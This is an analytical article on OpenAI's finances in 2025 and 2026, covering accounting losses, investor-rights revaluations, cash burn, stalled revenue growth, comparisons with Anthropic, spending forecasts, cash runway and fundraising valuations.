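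Stock pay is a real cost, so the $9.3 billion operating loss is the best single measure of how far OpenAI was from covering its operating costs. The loss was 163% of revenue, compared with 160% in all of 2025.

The operating loss is also flawed, because it mixes the cost of present sales with the cost of future ones. Under GAAP, a company generally has to count research as a cost immediately, even if the resulting model earns revenue for a year or more. Without its $8.6 billion of research, OpenAI's operating loss would have been about $700 million. The company still isn't close to profitable, since customers would soon leave for newer models if it stopped developing its own. But a company that spends heavily on next year's products will look worse on this measure than one that has cut back, even if its current products earn just as much.

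### Why a higher valuation can increase a loss

More than half of the net loss came from the $12.4 billion revaluation of investors' rights. Until OpenAI finished converting to a for-profit corporation in October 2025, its investors held convertible interests, which were rights to a stake in the company that could later turn into shares. The Energy Mag explains that US accounting rules treated these rights as liabilities, or things OpenAI owed, and that OpenAI had to revalue them as the company became more valuable.

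Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for a right to 1% of a company worth $100 billion. The company records $1 billion of cash and a $1 billion liability. A year later, new investors value the company at $200 billion. The right is worth $2 billion, so the company raises the liability to $2 billion and records the extra $1 billion as a loss, even though it has paid nothing. If the investor then exchanges the right for shares, the liability disappears and shareholders' equity rises by $2 billion, again without any payment.

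This looks perverse because the accounts include only one side of what happened. The company became $100 billion more valuable, but GAAP does not let it record that as income. It does have to record the $1 billion of the gain that belongs to the investor, because the other owners won't get it. (If the investor had bought ordinary shares at the start, the company would never have revalued them and there would be no loss.)

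If the company's value fell back to $100 billion, it would instead record a $1 billion gain. A company in serious trouble could therefore report a net profit solely because its value had fallen.

The reports on the first quarter do not identify the rights behind the $12.4 billion. It is a little surprising that any were left. In June, a person familiar with OpenAI's finances told the Financial Times that the company did not expect the previous year's charge to recur after the conversion, but by then it had already recorded another one. One possible explanation is warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. OpenAI's 2025 accounts list warrants alongside the convertible interests, and any that remained would have become more valuable when the company's valuation rose in the March funding round.

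### The same effect in the 2025 accounts

The revaluation was much larger in 2025. These are the audited figures that Zitron obtained, next to those for the first quarter:

| | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | $20.92bn | $9.3bn |
| Plus revaluation of investors' rights | $41.55bn | $12.4bn |
| Minus other items | $2.12bn | about $0.4bn |
| Net loss | $60.35bn | $21.3bn |
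| Minus outside owners' share | $21.82bn | not known |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | $38.53bn | not known |

The $21.82 billion is a normal deduction. When a parent company controls a business that it only partly owns, it reports the business's whole loss and then deducts the other owners' share, which divides the loss among the owners without reducing it. Zitron describes the $21.82 billion as costs that OpenAI removed, and wrote of a similar deduction in 2024 that it was unclear what it meant.

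The first quarter's $21.3 billion loss is probably better compared with the $60.35 billion figure than with the $38.5 billion used in headlines. The quarter's operating loss and revaluation add up to slightly more than $21.3 billion, so any deduction for outside owners was probably small.

The Financial Times put OpenAI's underlying loss for 2025 at about $8 billion, excluding the revaluation, stock pay, computing credits from Microsoft and other non-cash items. It makes more sense to compare that figure with the full net loss of $60.35 billion than with the $38.5 billion loss. Subtracting the full revaluation of $41.55 billion from the full net loss leaves $18.8 billion, so the other non-cash items must have come to nearly $11 billion. The newspaper put the revaluation at roughly $30 billion, which may be the part that fell on OpenAI after the outside owners' share. Subtracting that from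 $38.5 billion would leave $8.5 billion, too little to cover both the underlying loss and stock pay, which was $2.5 billion in the first half alone.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Growing Fast. Its Losses Are Growing Faster* says that the $8 billion leaves out things that "should be one-time costs". That description fits most of the revaluation but not stock pay, which OpenAI has to count every quarter. The article also calls the $38.5 billion loss a "burn rate", although most of it did not involve cash.

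Zitron seems to have made a similar mistake before the audited accounts came out. OpenAI's net loss appeared to have jumped from $13.5 billion in six months to about $12 billion in three, and Zitron asked where the money was going. Some of that loss was probably not money spent, because the revaluation made up about two-thirds of the year's net loss.

OpenAI's net loss in this period mostly reflected the company's rising valuation. Net loss is still useful because, unlike operating loss, it includes interest, which matters for a company that borrows heavily. It also shows what the owners lost on paper after everyone else's claims.

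### Why OpenAI paid out less cash than it lost

The $3.25 billion gap between the adjusted operating loss and the cash burn is the hardest to explain. Stock pay can't explain it, since the adjusted loss already excludes it. A similar gap existed a year earlier. *OpenAI's First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, 2025) reported a cash burn of $2.5 billion for the first half of 2025, far below the $13.5 billion net loss, although some of that difference was revaluation and stock pay.

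Unpaid bills are the most obvious possible explanation for the gap. If Microsoft supplies $1 billion of computing in March and OpenAI pays for it in May, the cost belongs to the first quarter and the cash leaves in the second. OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025, about two and a half months of Microsoft's average charges that year. But paying those bills would have used cash in the first quarter, so unpaid bills reduce the burn only if the total owed keeps growing. The debt to Microsoft would have had to almost double in three months, to $6.9 billion, to explain the whole gap. The amount OpenAI owed Microsoft at the end of March is not public, and neither is the amount it owed its other suppliers.

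OpenAI also paid for some computing with Microsoft credits instead of cash. Microsoft presumably supplied these credits as part of its investment, in return for a stake in OpenAI. OpenAI would record the computing as a cost when it used it, without spending cash. The Financial Times documented these credits for 2025, but not their size. If stock pay had already reached $2.3 billion a quarter by the second half of 2025, it came to about $7.1 billion for the year. That leaves at least about $3.7 billion of the $10.8 billion in non-cash items for credits and anything else, or more than $900 million a quarter. Whether OpenAI still had credits to use in early 2026 has not been reported. If it did and used them at that rate, they would explain more than a quarter of the gap.

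Interest probably explains a smaller part of why the burn was less than the operating loss, because it brings in cash but does not count towards the operating result. OpenAI began the quarter with $40 billion in cash and securities, which would earn about $400 million in three months at 4% a year. That matches the small remainder between the operating loss and the net loss.

Customers who pay in advance have the same effect, because OpenAI gets their cash before it can count the revenue. OpenAI sells yearly plans, so this must have happened, but nobody has reported the amount. The amount from consumers was probably not large. A $240 yearly plan bought halfway through the quarter leaves $210 of cash that is not yet revenue at the end of the quarter. To explain $1 billion of the gap, nearly 5 million people would have needed to start one, and ChatGPT added only 8 million paying customers of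 any kind. Large companies that pay for a year of service up front could have contributed more.

Depreciation, the usual textbook reason for a loss to exceed cash burn, may not explain the gap here. A company that buys a $5 million server and expects it to last five years records a cost of $1 million a year. It pays the full $5 million in the first year, and cash burn normally includes spending on equipment. In later years it records the cost without paying anything, so its loss is larger than its burn. But a company that buys more equipment every year will tend to burn more than it loses. OpenAI also rented most of its computing, and its depreciation for the quarter is not public.

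Documents support only the unpaid Microsoft bills and the computing credits, and those documents cover 2025. If credits and interest together came to $1.3 billion, almost $2 billion remains for unpaid bills, advance payments and everything else. That estimate is believable for a company whose computing costs were growing this fast, but it relies on the previous year's accounts.

### What the $3.7 billion can and can't tell you

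Cash burn is the money OpenAI had to take from its savings during the quarter, so it is the measure to use for working out how long the company can go on without raising more. It is sometimes mistaken for the quarter's running costs, which were about $15 billion, roughly four times the burn. OpenAI probably paid out more than $9 billion in cash, but customers' payments covered most of that.

Checking the figure against the cash balance requires knowing how much investors paid in. OpenAI ended the quarter with $33 billion more in cash than it started with because part of the new funding had arrived, as The Next Web pointed out.

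Cash burn also depends on when bills fall due, so a single quarter is a poor guide to a year. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) repeated a warning from The Information that burn could swing from one quarter to the next. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported a full-year forecast about three times what the first quarter's pace would produce.

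If OpenAI burns $45 billion in 2026, $41.3 billion of it will fall between April and December. Its adjusted losses for the second and third quarters totaled $21 billion, so unless the fourth-quarter loss is nearly twice the third's, OpenAI will have burned more cash in those nine months than it lost on the adjusted measure. In the first quarter, the adjusted loss was larger than the cash burn. Some of the later cash may have gone on equipment or deposits for future computing, but some of it probably paid for costs that OpenAI had already counted by the end of March.

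## Whether growth can pay for the spending

OpenAI does not expect to make a profit for several years, but it tells investors that growth will eventually cover its costs. Its March funding announcement described a "flywheel" in which more computing produces better models, better models make better products, and better products "drive faster adoption, more revenue and more cashflow", which can pay for more computing. The company said this brings "meaningful operating leverage" over time, meaning that revenue grows faster than costs.

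The argument works only if four things are true:

1. Revenue keeps growing fast.
2. Each dollar of revenue gets cheaper to serve.
3. Research and other spending grows more slowly than revenue.
4. OpenAI's funding lasts until revenue catches up with costs.

The evidence is strongest for fast revenue growth and weakest for restraint in spending, including on research. OpenAI will probably beat its 2026 revenue target by about $5 billion, but it expects to burn about $20 billion more cash than it planned.

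Zitron rejects the whole argument. He wrote in May that "nothing has changed about the core economics of generative AI" that would make it profitable. The best case for his view is that OpenAI gets few of the usual benefits of size, so growth could increase its losses. It has to buy more computing as customers send more requests, train new models before rivals overtake the old ones, and pass savings on to customers whenever a competitor cuts prices.

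Zitron also applied the first quarter's adjusted margin of minus 122% to the $30 billion revenue target and got a loss of $36.6 billion for 2026. OpenAI's adjusted losses for the first three quarters total about $28 billion, including $10.9 billion in the third, so his figure will be too low if the fourth-quarter loss is more than $8.7 billion.

### Revenue against the targets

OpenAI had $22.4 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and needs another $7.6 billion to reach $30 billion for the year. If its annualised revenue stays at about $50 billion through the fourth quarter, it will bring in about $12.5 billion that quarter and about $35 billion for the year. According to Dina, the company's latest forecast is also $35 billion.

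The target looked less safe in August, because OpenAI had already missed its goal of 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users in 2025 and second-quarter revenue had grown only 18%. Two more quarters of 18% growth would have brought the year's revenue to $29.6 billion, just short of the target. Third-quarter growth of almost 50% removed that doubt.

Growth then seems to have stopped. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about where it had been two months earlier. (The headline understates the problem, because revenue itself had stagnated, not just its growth rate.)

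The November figure was also about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations, which must have been around $62 billion. Steady growth from $50 billion in September to the $70 billion OpenAI had forecast for the end of December would have put it at almost exactly that level in November. Annualised revenue would have to grow by 40% in a month to get from the November figure to $70 billion.

The Journal's report partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model, but that model came out in November, so it can't explain why revenue did not grow in October. Google's Neon model and Amazon's Ergo, which Forlini mentions as new competition, arrived even later. Perhaps September's figure reflected an unusually good few weeks, or customers moved to cheaper models and paid less for the same work, though there is little evidence for either explanation.

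Two flat months are not enough to show that growth is over. OpenAI also started the year slowly, and then its quarterly revenue rose by half in the summer. Its forecast for 2027 is much harder to believe. OpenAI expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion. Starting from $12.5 billion a quarter, revenue would have to grow by about 32% every quarter to reach that total, compared with the average of about 25% it will have had in 2026. If it kept growing at 25%, revenue in 2027 would be about $90 billion, and with no growth it would be $50 billion.

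OpenAI told Forlini that it was becoming an "increasingly diversified business" and pointed to advertising and its cybersecurity products. Advertising is growing quickly, but its recent annualised revenue of $3 billion is only 3% of the revenue OpenAI expects in 2027.

### Cheaper tokens and cheaper revenue

OpenAI says in its flywheel statement that better software and chips reduce the cost of serving each token. That is very likely true, but profit depends on the serving cost per dollar of revenue, which is also affected by the price OpenAI charges.

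Suppose a million tokens cost OpenAI $3 to produce and sell for $5. Direct costs then take 60 cents of each dollar of revenue. If the cost falls to $2 and competition pushes the price down to $3.33, that share stays the same. But OpenAI now makes a gross profit of $1.33 per million tokens instead of $2, so it has to sell 50% more tokens to earn the same total.

OpenAI cut prices in the summer, and Neon has since been gaining market share, according to data Forlini cites from OpenRouter. OpenRouter lets developers use many companies' models through one account. When switching is that easy, customers are likely to get most of the benefit of falling costs.

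Anthropic earned more than OpenAI even though some of its customers complained about high bills, which is evidence against the bleakest version of this argument. One early tester quoted by Forlini did not recommend GPT-6.2 over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Customers will pay extra for a model they think is better, but a company can charge extra only while it stays ahead, which takes research.

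There is little public evidence on OpenAI's own costs per dollar of revenue. Its gross margin was 39% in the first quarter, probably higher than a year earlier but below the 2025 average. No figures for the second or third quarter have come out.

Some older figures from Friar are less encouraging than she intended. She compared OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electrical power it draws, with annualised revenue:

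| End of year | Computing capacity | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2bn | $10bn |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6bn | $10bn |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | more than $20bn | about $10.5bn |

Friar presented this as evidence that more computing leads to more revenue. It could equally mean that more revenue let OpenAI rent more computing, and her flywheel assumes both. Revenue per gigawatt barely changed in two years. If it stays the same, OpenAI has to triple its capacity to triple its revenue, and its computing costs will grow more slowly than revenue only if each gigawatt gets cheaper. The table shows little sign of operating leverage before 2026, although it doesn't show the cost of serving customers because the capacity includes training.

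### Costs in the second and third quarters

The adjusted results for 2026 show how total costs have moved since then. Dina gives OpenAI's adjusted operating margin as minus 150% for the second quarter and minus 109% for the third. Adding each quarter's adjusted loss to its revenue gives its adjusted costs, which leave out stock pay:

| 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted loss | Adjusted costs | Costs per dollar of revenue |
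|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $5.7bn | $7.0bn | $12.7bn | $2.22 |
| Second quarter | $6.7bn | $10.1bn | $16.8bn | $2.50 |
| Third quarter | $10bn | $10.9bn | $20.9bn | $2.09 |

The improvement in the third quarter mostly made up for a bad second quarter. Over the first nine months of the year, OpenAI lost $1.25 for every dollar of revenue, slightly more than in the first quarter.

To shrink its loss, OpenAI has to add less than a dollar of cost for each dollar of revenue it adds. It added about $1.90 from the first quarter to the third and about $1.25 from the second to the third, so its loss grew over both periods. If every further dollar of revenue also came with $1.25 of costs, OpenAI's costs per dollar of revenue would fall from $2.09 towards $1.25 but never below it, and its losses would grow each quarter even as its margin improved.

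Starting from the third quarter's results, OpenAI would break even on the adjusted measure at these levels of revenue:

| Added cost per added dollar of revenue | Quarterly revenue needed | At an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 | never breaks even | never breaks even |
| 75 cents | $54bn | $214bn |
| 61 cents | $38bn | $152bn |
| 50 cents | $32bn | $127bn |

That row assumes that the direct cost of serving customers stays at 61 cents per dollar of revenue, as in the first quarter, and that spending on research, marketing and administration does not increase. If OpenAI grows steadily and meets its forecast for 2027, its revenue will be about $38 billion in the last quarter of that year. It could then break even, but only if it had kept all its other spending flat since September 2026.

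The $1.25 is an unreliable guide to the future because costs did not closely follow revenue. Costs rose by about $4 billion in each of the two quarters, while revenue rose by $1 billion in one and $3.3 billion in the other. You would expect this if costs mostly depend on computing that OpenAI ordered long before. If costs keep rising by $4 billion a quarter, the loss will shrink only when revenue grows by more than that. With annualised revenue flat at $50 billion, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $2.5 billion higher than the third quarter's, so another $4 billion of costs would take the adjusted loss to over $12 billion.

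### Whether research can grow more slowly than revenue

From the first quarter to the third, revenue rose by 75% and adjusted costs by 65%. The cost of serving customers, OpenAI's other spending, or both must therefore have grown more slowly than revenue, but it is impossible to tell which without a breakdown. If the gross margin was still 39%, other spending rose by about 62%.

The evidence that OpenAI is getting its spending under control is weak. Through the first quarter of 2026, its research spending kept pace with revenue, at $1.47 per dollar of revenue in 2025 and $1.51 in the first quarter of 2026.

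The larger problem is that OpenAI's spending has far exceeded its plans. In December, The Information reported that spending had accelerated sharply in the second half of the year and that the company would burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts the earlier forecast, made in February, at $25 billion. Revenue was higher than planned over the same period, so weak sales can't explain the increase. Some of the extra cash may have gone toward deposits or equipment that will be useful later, but OpenAI has not said how much.

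OpenAI could choose to spend less on research. Friar said in November 2025 that the company had healthy margins and could break even if it wanted to (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*). The audited accounts make this hard to accept, because OpenAI would still have had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in 2025 if it had spent nothing on research. To break even, it would also have needed to cut marketing or free use, and all these cuts would soon have left it with an outdated model and fewer new customers.

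A more careful defence treats each model as an investment. A company pays to develop a model and earns money from it for a while, but meanwhile spends much more on the next one. It therefore reports a loss every year, even if every model eventually pays for itself. Once spending on new models levels off, the company becomes profitable.

Estimates by Sevilla and colleagues imply that OpenAI had roughly $2 billion left after paying for inference in the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model. At the average rate in its audited accounts, OpenAI would have spent about $6.4 billion on research in four months. By this rough comparison, its gross profit covered less than a third of its research spending.

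This shows how little time a leading model has to earn back its cost, though it does not prove that GPT-5 failed to pay for itself. GPT-5 may have kept earning money after December, and much of that research was for later models. If rivals force OpenAI to replace its best model every few months, research spending may never level off.

### Anthropic's results

Anthropic is the best evidence that a leading AI company can come close to covering its costs. In the third quarter, it had an adjusted operating margin of 15%, compared with minus 109% for OpenAI. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, or 3% of revenue, while OpenAI's was about $13.5 billion, or 135% of revenue.

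The two Anthropic figures differ by about $3.1 billion, probably mostly because only the operating loss includes stock pay. Anthropic was therefore not strictly profitable either, though it was far closer than OpenAI.

Zitron had already argued in May that the operating profit Anthropic expected for the second quarter came entirely from a temporary discount on computing from Elon Musk. He may have been right about that quarter, but in the third, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing at higher prices and still made an adjusted profit. This suggests that its business does not depend on a discount.

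Even if OpenAI had earned Anthropic's $17 billion in the third quarter without spending more, it would have had an adjusted loss of nearly $4 billion, so its smaller revenue doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI pays to serve more than a billion free users. Smith noted in 2025 that Anthropic was avoiding image and video generation, which need far more computing. At the time, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from companies.

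Anthropic's success weakens Zitron's general claim about generative AI more than it helps OpenAI. It shows that customers will pay nearly enough to cover the costs of a company that trains leading models. But both companies sell to the same businesses, and if OpenAI keeps cutting prices to win those customers, Anthropic's margin may fall before OpenAI's turns positive.

### OpenAI's forecasts

In documents that OpenAI gave investors in summer 2025, it expected large losses through 2028, including an operating loss of about $74 billion in that year alone, and then a quick turn to profit by 2030. Smith, who relayed the Wall Street Journal's account of them, adds that OpenAI expected to have positive cash flow from 2029 or 2030. Its forecasts have since grown in both directions:

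| Date of forecast or report | Revenue | Cash burn | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about $200bn in 2030 | $115bn through 2029 | $1.4tn of commitments over eight years |
| February 2026 | more than $280bn in 2030 | $25bn in 2026 | about $600bn by 2030 |
| May 2026 | not reported | about $305bn from 2026 to 2030 | not reported |
| July 2026 | about $36bn in 2026, $350bn in 2030 | $278bn from 2026 to 2030 | about $856bn from 2026 to 2030 |
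| December 2026 | $35bn in 2026, $105bn in 2027 | $45bn in 2026, $40bn in 2027 | $750bn of commitments through 2030 |

The July figures come from a presentation for a computing deal. In *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, Stan (2026) compares the presentation with the earlier forecasts. CNBC and Reuters reported February's revenue forecast alongside the computing target. Stan warns that the February target covered "compute" while the July figure covered "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the increase may only be a change of definition.

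Revenue is ahead of the 2025 plan. The $74 billion loss forecast for 2028 was about three-quarters of that year's expected revenue, which implies revenue of around $100 billion. OpenAI now expects to pass that level in 2027. Its record on cash is much worse. In 2025 it forecast that it would burn cash equal to 57% of revenue in both 2026 and 2027. The latest figures are 129% for 2026 and 38% for 2027, so OpenAI has missed its forecast for 2026, which is nearly over, and become more optimistic about 2027.

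Stan points out that the $278 billion was $27 billion better than the May forecast, although the press treated it as alarming. Most of that improvement may already be gone. If the July presentation still assumed a $25 billion burn in 2026, and nothing else has changed, the total is now nearly $300 billion.

The July forecast also leaves little room for error. If revenue grew at a steady rate from $105 billion in 2027 to $350 billion in 2030, it would total about $880 billion from 2026 through 2030, and computing and infrastructure would use up almost all of it. OpenAI would still have to pay for staff, marketing and Microsoft's revenue share. The forecast cash burn is lower than might be expected from those figures because, as Stan explains, partners are paying for much of the construction. OpenAI avoids the upfront cost, but it will presumably have to pay the partners to use what they build.

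None of these reports gives a new date for profit. In June, The Next Web still put it at the end of the decade. OpenAI could burn a total of $278 billion by the end of 2030 and still have positive cash flow that year, but it would then have burned more than $278 billion before 2030.

### How long the money lasts

OpenAI had $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, up from $40 billion three months earlier. How long that would have lasted without any new money depends heavily on the rate of burn:

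| Rate of burn after March 2026 | When $73bn would run out |
|---|---|
| $3.7bn a quarter, as in the first quarter | early 2031 |
| $13.8bn a quarter, the average needed to reach $45bn for 2026 | around the end of July 2027 |
| $41.3bn over the rest of 2026, then $40bn a year | around October 2027 |

More money has come in since. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had more than $130 billion "on its balance sheet" at the end of September, according to Radar Digital. That phrase could mean cash alone or include other assets, and the publicly known funding does not easily add up to that much cash.

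OpenAI did not receive all of the $122 billion committed in its March funding round at once. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, but $35 billion of Amazon's money depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The rise in OpenAI's cash during the first quarter suggests that about $37 billion had arrived by the end of March, which would leave roughly $50 billion still to come that was not subject to Amazon's conditions. To reach $130 billion in cash by September, OpenAI would have needed at least $64 billion of new money, even if its quarterly cash burn did not rise above the first-quarter level. Either it had other funding, such as loans or some of Amazon's conditional money, or the $130 billion is not all cash.

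If all of the money is cash, OpenAI has enough for the next two years. After burning $13.8 billion in the fourth quarter and $40 billion in 2027, the company would have about $76 billion left. The July forecast implies an average burn of around $64 billion a year from 2028 to 2030, so the money would run out in early 2029, before the expected profits.

OpenAI needs to raise much more money. It began 2026 with $40 billion, and investors committed $122 billion in March and another $11 billion in the autumn, which brings the total to $173 billion. That is $105 billion less than its forecast cash burn through 2030. The gap is a little larger than the $93.5 billion that Radar Digital says Anthropic raised in its record IPO. OpenAI also had a credit line of about $4.7 billion in March, enough to cover just over five weeks at its 2026 rate of burn.

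These estimates assume that revenue grows as planned. If revenue stayed at $50 billion in 2027, OpenAI would have $55 billion less than it expects. It would burn about $95 billion that year if its costs didn't change, or a little over $60 billion if it could avoid the direct cost of serving the customers it failed to gain. How much it burned would depend largely on whether its computing contracts let it cancel capacity it doesn't need.

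Friar says OpenAI's commitments are at least partly flexible. She describes contracts with "flexibility across providers and hardware types" and capital "committed in tranches against real demand signals". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* doubted, with good reason, that OpenAI was being so careful. The $750 billion of commitments through 2030 is 15 times OpenAI's annualised revenue, and Smith reported that the company was spending almost $100 billion on backup capacity alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that having too little computing is a bigger risk than having too much. He may be right for a company whose customers leave when a rival's model is better, but excess computing would be very hard to finance.

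Tom's Hardware also describes the industry as a circular economy, in which one company's investment pays for another's products and little outside revenue comes in. That is a fair description of the funding, since Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank provided 90% of the March round, and OpenAI buys computing from Amazon and chips from Nvidia. The commitments of March and the autumn total nearly four times the revenue OpenAI expects for the year. Customers' payments are still real, but the arrangement means that some of OpenAI's main funders could face weaker sales at the same time as OpenAI.

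### What investors will pay

When OpenAI raised money in March, its $852 billion valuation was about 35 times its annualised revenue of $24 billion. In the autumn, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 25 times annualised revenue of $50 billion. Investors were paying less for each dollar of revenue even before they knew that growth had stalled.

Zitron had predicted that OpenAI would find it much harder to raise money at or above $852 billion if investors thought it was falling behind. OpenAI did struggle to raise money, but at a higher valuation than that. In September it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. It later lowered its goal to up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. It secured about $11 billion and gave investors more time to commit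 the rest. Faisal cites the Financial Times, which quoted a financial adviser as saying that none of their wealthy clients was interested and that existing investors had faced "lots of arm twisting".

Investors can compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which went public in November at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. On the same basis, OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is 31 times revenue, although OpenAI loses far more money. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

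OpenAI plans to use debt to fund its growth, but loans are expensive because it has no credit rating from the major agencies. The planned listing in the first half of 2027 therefore matters a great deal. It could raise money from the public, and it would release Amazon's $35 billion if OpenAI hasn't already reached the technological milestone. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI may have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood around AI improves quickly.
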